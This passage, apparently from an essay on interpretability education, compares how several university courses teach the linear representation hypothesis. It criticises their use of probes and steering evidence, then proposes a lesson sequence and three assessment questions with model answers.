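Limiting the map to simple functions is not enough in high dimensions. The rule x² + y² separates the two circles once a threshold is fitted, but a general quadratic function of 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million coefficients for the products alone, so it could fit almost any labels on a few thousand texts. A researcher who suspects a magnitude code would first have to narrow the search to a few dimensions, chosen for a reason that doesn't depend on the labels.

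## How courses teach the material, and how to teach it with its exceptions

University courses in 2026 differ in when and why they introduce the linear representation hypothesis. Some present it early, as the reason to expect steering to work. In others, students train probes and build steering vectors without hearing its name.

### Where courses put the claim

Northeastern University (2026) runs a course called Neural Mechanics, in which small teams study how language models encode a concept from outside computer science. Zhong teaches STAT 992 at the University of Wisconsin, and Mueller teaches CS 505 at Boston University. Courses at UChicago and Stanford also cover interpretability. ARENA is a programme of coding exercises for people entering AI safety research, and *Linear Probes* is an unofficial guide to its chapter on probing.

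| Course | Order of topics | Role of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Mechanics, Northeastern | Steering in week 2, geometry in week 4, causal tests in week 5, probes in week 6 | The reason to expect steering to work |
| STAT 992, Wisconsin | Principal components, word embeddings, transformers, then steering and model editing | A finding that extends older statistical methods |
| Chicago's course | Circuits, the geometry of representations, then superposition | Formal definitions and a proof that connects them |
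| CS 505, Boston | Probes with control tasks, causal tests, removing features, then editing facts | Unnamed in the lecture on interpretability |
| CS 221M, Stanford | Principal components, probes, then mean-difference steering | Unnamed in the lecture on probes |
| ARENA, linear probes | A plot of the activations, choice of layer, transfer to new data, then intervention | Unnamed in the guide, where students test one direction at a time |

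Northeastern's students start steering four weeks before they learn about control tasks. The lesson on probes is one of the most critical in the course, and it would be useful before their first experiment. In Neural Mechanics' *Probing* (2026), students see the original Othello results, in which linear probes did badly and nonlinear ones did well, and discuss what went wrong. Bau (2026), who teaches the course and helped write the Othello paper, later called a story from class, apparently this one, a "personal lesson of how to do probing wrong".

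Zhong begins with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. It can break photographs of faces into a few typical patterns, and when applied to the genes of Europeans, it roughly reproduces a map of Europe. Zhong then presents word embeddings and transformers as further examples of low-dimensional structure. This version of the claim allows a concept to fill a low-dimensional subspace, so the weekday circle fits it without being treated as an exception. But principal component analysis returns directions for any dataset, whether or not a network uses them, so finding them is not evidence for the hypothesis.

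In Chicago, Todd Nief, who helped develop dual steering, gives the lecture on geometry. Students read both papers by Park and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark's study of truth directions, so they see the premises that connect the methods. Two days later, they read *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose overlapping directions fit poorly with some of those premises. An instructor could ask the class to find the conflict as part of "Roast or Toast", an existing assignment in which students criticize a paper or propose an extension of it.

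Mueller teaches concept removal through a classifier meant to predict people's professions from their biographies. Its output matched the person's profession 63% of the time and their gender 87% of the time. Researchers looked for the sparse autoencoder features with the most influence on the classifier and deleted those that seemed related to gender. The figures changed to 89% for profession and 54% for gender, and retraining the classifier improved them to 93% and 52%. The example assumes the linear representation hypothesis without naming it, because a sparse autoencoder describes every activation as a sum of directions. Leaving out the name can make the assumption harder for students to notice.

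### The exam story

Courses at Northeastern and Stanford use nearly the same example to explain why a probe that classifies well can give a poor steering direction. A teacher wants more students to pass the final exam. Students who pass tend to have spent more time on homework and got higher marks for it, and the two are correlated. In Bau's version, logistic regression separates the groups well, but its direction points towards higher marks and less time on homework. Following it would mean that the teacher marks more generously and the students work less. The mean difference points towards higher marks and more time on homework.

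This is the same effect as in the artificial dataset with correlated entries, and the story makes it easy to remember. Stanford's *Probes* teaches that probes "don't inform causal interventions", which goes too far. Nanda and colleagues used directions from linear probes to change the Othello model's moves, and multiplying a probe's weights by the covariance of the data can give a better steering direction.

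The mean difference is also unreliable as advice on what to change. It includes higher marks, but giving everyone higher marks would not teach them anything. Bau claims only that if one of the measured variables affects the outcome, the mean difference is less likely than logistic regression to miss it. But perhaps none of them affects the outcome, just as people carry umbrellas when it rains but the umbrellas don't cause the rain.

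### Evidence that counts twice

In its notes on steering, Northeastern University cites the success of linear probes and steering vectors as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. A few pages later, it gives the hypothesis as the reason to expect steering to work. In its notes on geometry, it also cites the success of a simple mean-difference classifier as support for the hypothesis.

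Such reasoning isn't always circular. If steering works for sentiment, that can support the general claim, which can then justify trying to steer humour. The reasoning becomes circular if the humour result is counted as both an application of the claim and proof of it. It is also weak if the experiment would probably have succeeded even if the claim were false.

Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a direction for humour. A probe would succeed 95% of the time if the direction exists and 80% of the time if it doesn't, because jokes also differ from other sentences in vocabulary. A success then raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, while a failure lowers it to 20%, so a failure is much more informative. If the sentences were better matched, and a probe would succeed only 10% of the time without a humour direction, a success would raise the probability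 to 90%.

Small datasets can make success look even more impressive. A Northeastern exercise has students collect 20 to 30 puns and as many ordinary sentences, then compute a "pun direction". Even if the activations were pure noise, with 4,096 entries per activation and 30 activations per group, the two groups' average scores along their mean-difference vector would be more than 16 standard deviations apart. Testing the direction on held-out sentences, as the exercise requires, solves this problem. But a useless direction will still classify at least eight of ten held-out sentences correctly about 5% of the time, and the best of three independent layers will do so about 16% of the time.

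Researchers reason in much the same way. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) cites the success of probes and steering as support for linearity, then uses linearity to justify a new steering method. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also treats steering results as support for the hypothesis, but warns that the results depend heavily on the layer, strength, prompts and model. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists nearly 40 papers that use the hypothesis to justify a method, 11 that offer supporting examples and six that offer counterexamples.

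### Concepts that resist steering

Early in the semester, each team at Northeastern has to show that it can steer a concept. If the first concept doesn't respond well, the course notes advise trying another from the team's list. This makes sense for planning, since a team needs something to study for the next three months, but it also hides the failed steering attempts.

If half of all concepts respond to steering and each team tries up to three, seven out of eight teams will find one that works. A student watching the presentations would conclude that steering nearly always works.

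Some of the successes will also be due to chance. The assignment requires at least five test examples. With five, a vector that moves each output up or down at random will move at least four in the right direction 19% of the time. A team that tries three such vectors has a 46% chance of at least one apparent success.

Trying again is legitimate, as long as the team records every concept, layer and strength it tried. Researchers found the linear structure of the Othello model because they tried new labels. In the same course, Northeastern University's *Tutorial* on probes already tells students to report when they fail to detect a concept. Doing the same for steering would give the class a table of successes and failures that is more useful than any single project. One ARENA exercise goes further and has students explain a failed steering experiment.

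A failed probe or intervention can have more than one explanation. According to the tutorial, if a probe succeeds but an intervention has no effect, the information is present but the model doesn't use it. The intervention may instead have used the wrong direction, layer or strength. If the probe fails but copying the activation changes the output, the tutorial's explanation is that the model uses the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. But copying a whole activation transfers everything in it, and the probe may have failed because it had the wrong labels, as in the Othello case.

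The tutorial also overstates what TCAV shows. TCAV trains a linear classifier for a concept, then calculates the fraction of examples for which a small step along the classifier's weights would raise the score of a given prediction. The tutorial interprets a result of 0.82 as meaning that 82% of examples use the concept. But if the score were a dot product of the activation with a fixed vector, a step in any direction would raise it for every example or for none. A random direction would then get a perfect result half the time, so TCAV needs random directions as a control.

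### Directions that only look perpendicular

In Northeastern's superposition example, the diagonal has a cosine of 0.71 with each axis, though the notes call it nearly orthogonal to both. Two random directions in d dimensions have a root-mean-square cosine of 1/√d. In the plane, where d = 2, this is also 0.71, so the diagonal is no closer to perpendicular than a typical random direction.

The error matters because students use cosines to judge their own results. A student who learns that a cosine of 0.71 means "nearly orthogonal" may treat two concept vectors as separate, even though steering along one changes the reading along the other by 71% as much as it changes its own.

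A short exercise can replace the example. Students sample pairs of random vectors in 2, 10, 100 and 768 dimensions and compute the typical cosine, which should be about 0.71, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.04. The results show why a drawing in the plane can't show more than two nearly perpendicular feature directions, and why this is much less of a problem in a real model.

### For and against starting with the claim

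The best argument for teaching the claim first is that it helps students work out methods they haven't seen, much more than a list of separate techniques would. A student who understands that a feature may have a direction can invent projection as a way to remove the feature. They can also predict what should happen when they reverse a steering vector or apply it to a new prompt.

Stating a claim clearly also encourages students to look for exceptions. In Bau's lecture on geometry, a student noted that all the assigned papers argued for linear representations and asked what the alternatives were. Bau replied that a hypothesis has to be falsifiable, and described a 1986 network that checks whether a six-pixel pattern has mirror symmetry. Each hidden neuron sums the pixels using weights with magnitudes of about 3.6, 7.1 and 14.2, so different combinations of pixels on one side of the pattern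 give different totals. Doubling a total can therefore indicate a different pixel rather than more of the same one. The student might not have asked about alternatives if the course had introduced probes and steering as unrelated tools.

The answer also exposed an ambiguity in what the course means by "linear". The notes on steering define a concept's strength as a dot product with one direction. In the lecture, Bau says that a concept with three or four dimensions is still linear if you can read each dimension with a dot product, and calls it an abuse of terminology to say otherwise. Students would therefore count the weekday circle as a refutation if they had learned only the definition in the notes, but not if they had heard the lecture.

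Lee and colleagues make the main argument against starting with the claim, although they are writing about research, not teaching. They warn that the hypothesis can become a slogan, where a researcher cites linear structure found for one feature at one layer to justify a linear method for another feature at another layer. This creates the illusion of a theoretical justification. They also point out that earlier observations remain valid even if the hypothesis turns out to be false in some setting. For example, a steering vector that made text more cheerful still did so, but the argument for choosing a linear method without trying others becomes weaker.

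Students who first learn the general claim that "concepts are directions" may think it justifies any probe or steering vector. They won't learn from it that the best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for steering. The danger comes mostly from the claim's generality, so it makes sense to start with a claim about one feature in one model and to present it as one that might fail.

### Evidence from other subjects

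Research on physics teaching gives some support to organizing a course around principles. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates sorted 24 mechanics problems. The undergraduates tended to group problems by visible features, such as springs or inclined planes, while the PhD students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them, such as conservation of energy.

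The study compared people with very different amounts of practice, so it doesn't show that hearing a principle first makes anyone an expert. It's also unclear what counts as a principle here. Probes, steering vectors and erasure all involve a direction, but that may be a surface feature, like the inclined plane. An expert might instead group experiments by what they can establish, putting steering with erasure because both can test whether a model uses a feature. An instructor could check how students group experiments by having them sort short descriptions before and after the course.

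Research on contrasting cases, examples that differ in a few important respects, suggests delaying the explanation until students have worked with the examples. In *Practicing Versus Inventing With Contrasting Cases*, Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011) taught adolescents about density and other physical ratios. One group learned the formulas and then practised on a set of cases. The other had to invent formulas for the same cases and heard the explanation afterwards. The groups applied the formulas to word problems equally well, but the second was better at recognizing the same structure in unrelated topics. *A Time for Telling* (Schwartz and Bransford, 1998) found that analysing cases prepared students to learn from a lecture but did not replace it.

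In the density lessons, explaining first led to less transfer, which counts against the argument that starting with the claim helps students transfer it to new methods. However, those students were learning a formula that was always correct, while students of interpretability also have to learn when a claim fails.

Counterexamples may work best in a refutation text, which states a common misconception, says that it is wrong, and explains why. A meta-analysis by Schroeder and Kucera (2022), *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, found that these texts improved learning by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with other texts. One for this material could read: "Many people think that an accurate probe shows that a model uses a feature. It doesn't, because the later layers may not use the direction the probe found."

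No published study seems to have tested any of these approaches for teaching linear representations. Northeastern invites its students to join a study of the course's learning outcomes, but a study of one course can't show which order works best unless some students learn the material in a different order. The research on other subjects is a reason to try these approaches, but we can't use it to predict how large the benefit would be for graduate students who already know linear algebra.

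### A lesson sequence

The following sequence would take two or three classes. The teacher starts with a claim, but explains how the methods differ only after students have seen them give conflicting results.

1. **A scoped claim.** The instructor specifies the model, layer, feature, dataset and required accuracy. For example: "At the final full stop of a film review, after layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe can tell positive reviews from negative ones with at least 90% accuracy, on films it has not seen." A separate claim covers use: "Adding the mean-difference vector there makes the model's continuation more positive for at least three quarters of neutral reviews."
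2. **Written predictions.** Before running any code, each student writes down the probability that reading, steering and erasure will succeed, and one result that would change their mind. The instructor can score each prediction by its squared error. Someone who gave a 90% chance to a method that fails gets a penalty of 0.81, and someone who said 60% gets 0.36.
3. **A toy dataset.** Students generate two groups of points, first with uncorrelated entries and then with a correlation of 0.8. They use the logistic and mean-difference directions to read, steer and erase. The directions agree on the first dataset and disagree on the second. Students try to explain why, and only then does the instructor introduce covariance and tell the exam story.
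4. **A real model.** Students test both claims about film reviews, using separate data to choose the strength of steering. They compare the vector with random vectors of the same length and record every attempt.
5. **A counterexample.** Students predict whether one vector can move every day of the week to the next, and then test it. A short refutation text explains why the days are easy to read even though no such vector exists.
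6. **A revised claim.** Students rewrite their original claim to fit the results, state what would refute the new version, and test it on new data.

The fourth step needs more than five prompts. With 40 prompts, a vector that moves outputs up or down at random has about a 2% chance of moving at least 27 in the right direction. A vector that works on three quarters of prompts has about a 90% chance of doing so. Students should also look at the prompts that moved the wrong way, because an average would not show them.

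The guide to ARENA's chapter describes the intervention as the strongest of four kinds of evidence. The other three are a visible separation, a clear best layer and transfer to new data. But in the study that the chapter follows, a direction computed from probable and improbable text also changed the model's answers about truth. Students therefore need to compare the intervention with one that uses a related concept's direction, as well as with ones that use random vectors.

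Testing the revised claim on new data prevents students from defending the original claim by changing its definition. For example, a student who changes "one direction" to "a two-dimensional subspace" after seeing the results for weekdays should predict the results for months before looking at them. An instructor with only one class session could give students the real model's results and keep the predictions, toy dataset and counterexample.

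### Three assessment questions

**Question 1.** Activations with and without a feature form two normally distributed groups of equal size. The average is (1, 1) without the feature and (3, 2) with it. Within each group, the first entry has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Probe A has weights (1, 0) and probe B has weights (2, 1), and both are about 76% accurate. Which direction is better for steering, and which is better for erasure?

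*Model answer.* Probe B's direction is better for both steering and erasure, because it is the mean difference, (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1). Adding this vector moves the average without the feature to (3, 2). Moving the same average along probe A's direction, (1, 0), until the first entry matches gives (3, 1), so the second entry is still wrong. Projecting out (2, 1) leaves only the direction (1, −2), along which both averages have a dot product of −1, so no linear probe can separate the groups. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves the second entry, which still averages 1 in one group and 2 in the other, so a new probe can reach 69% accuracy. Comparing the original probes' accuracies would not reveal this difference, because they are nearly equal.

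**Question 2.** In the mirror-detecting network, all pixels other than 1 and 2 are off. One neuron receives a total of 0 when pixels 1 and 2 are both off, 3.6 when only pixel 1 is on, −7.1 when only pixel 2 is on, and −3.5 when both are on. Which of the two pixels can a linear probe read from this total? Can adding a fixed number to the total have the same effect as switching pixel 1 on?

*Model answer.* In increasing order, the totals are −7.1, −3.5, 0 and 3.6. Pixel 2 is on for the two lowest, so any threshold between −3.5 and 0 classifies it perfectly. Pixel 1 is off, on, off and on, so no single threshold classifies more than three of the four cases correctly. But adding 3.6 switches pixel 1 on whenever it is off, since 0 becomes 3.6 and −7.1 becomes −3.5. Steering therefore works for a feature that a linear probe can't read reliably. An answer that calls the code nonlinear and concludes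 that all linear methods fail is wrong.

**Question 3.** A student poster reads: "Language models represent humour linearly. Our probe was 95% accurate, and steering made the text funnier on four of five prompts." The team had already tried two other concepts without success. What does the evidence support, and how should the team rewrite its claim?

*Model answer.* The probe may show that one model forms a feature related to humour at one layer. The team needs to rule out vocabulary as an explanation, for example by testing jokes against serious sentences that use the same words. The steering result is weak. A vector with no consistent effect would do as well 19% of the time, and three attempts with such vectors would produce at least one result this good 46% of the time. A better version would read: "In this model, at layer 15, a linear probe distinguished our puns from our ordinary sentences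 with 95% accuracy on held-out examples. Steering made the text funnier on four of five prompts, after failing for two other concepts. We have not yet compared it with random vectors." Students should not conclude that the model lacks a humour direction, because these weak results are not evidence against one.
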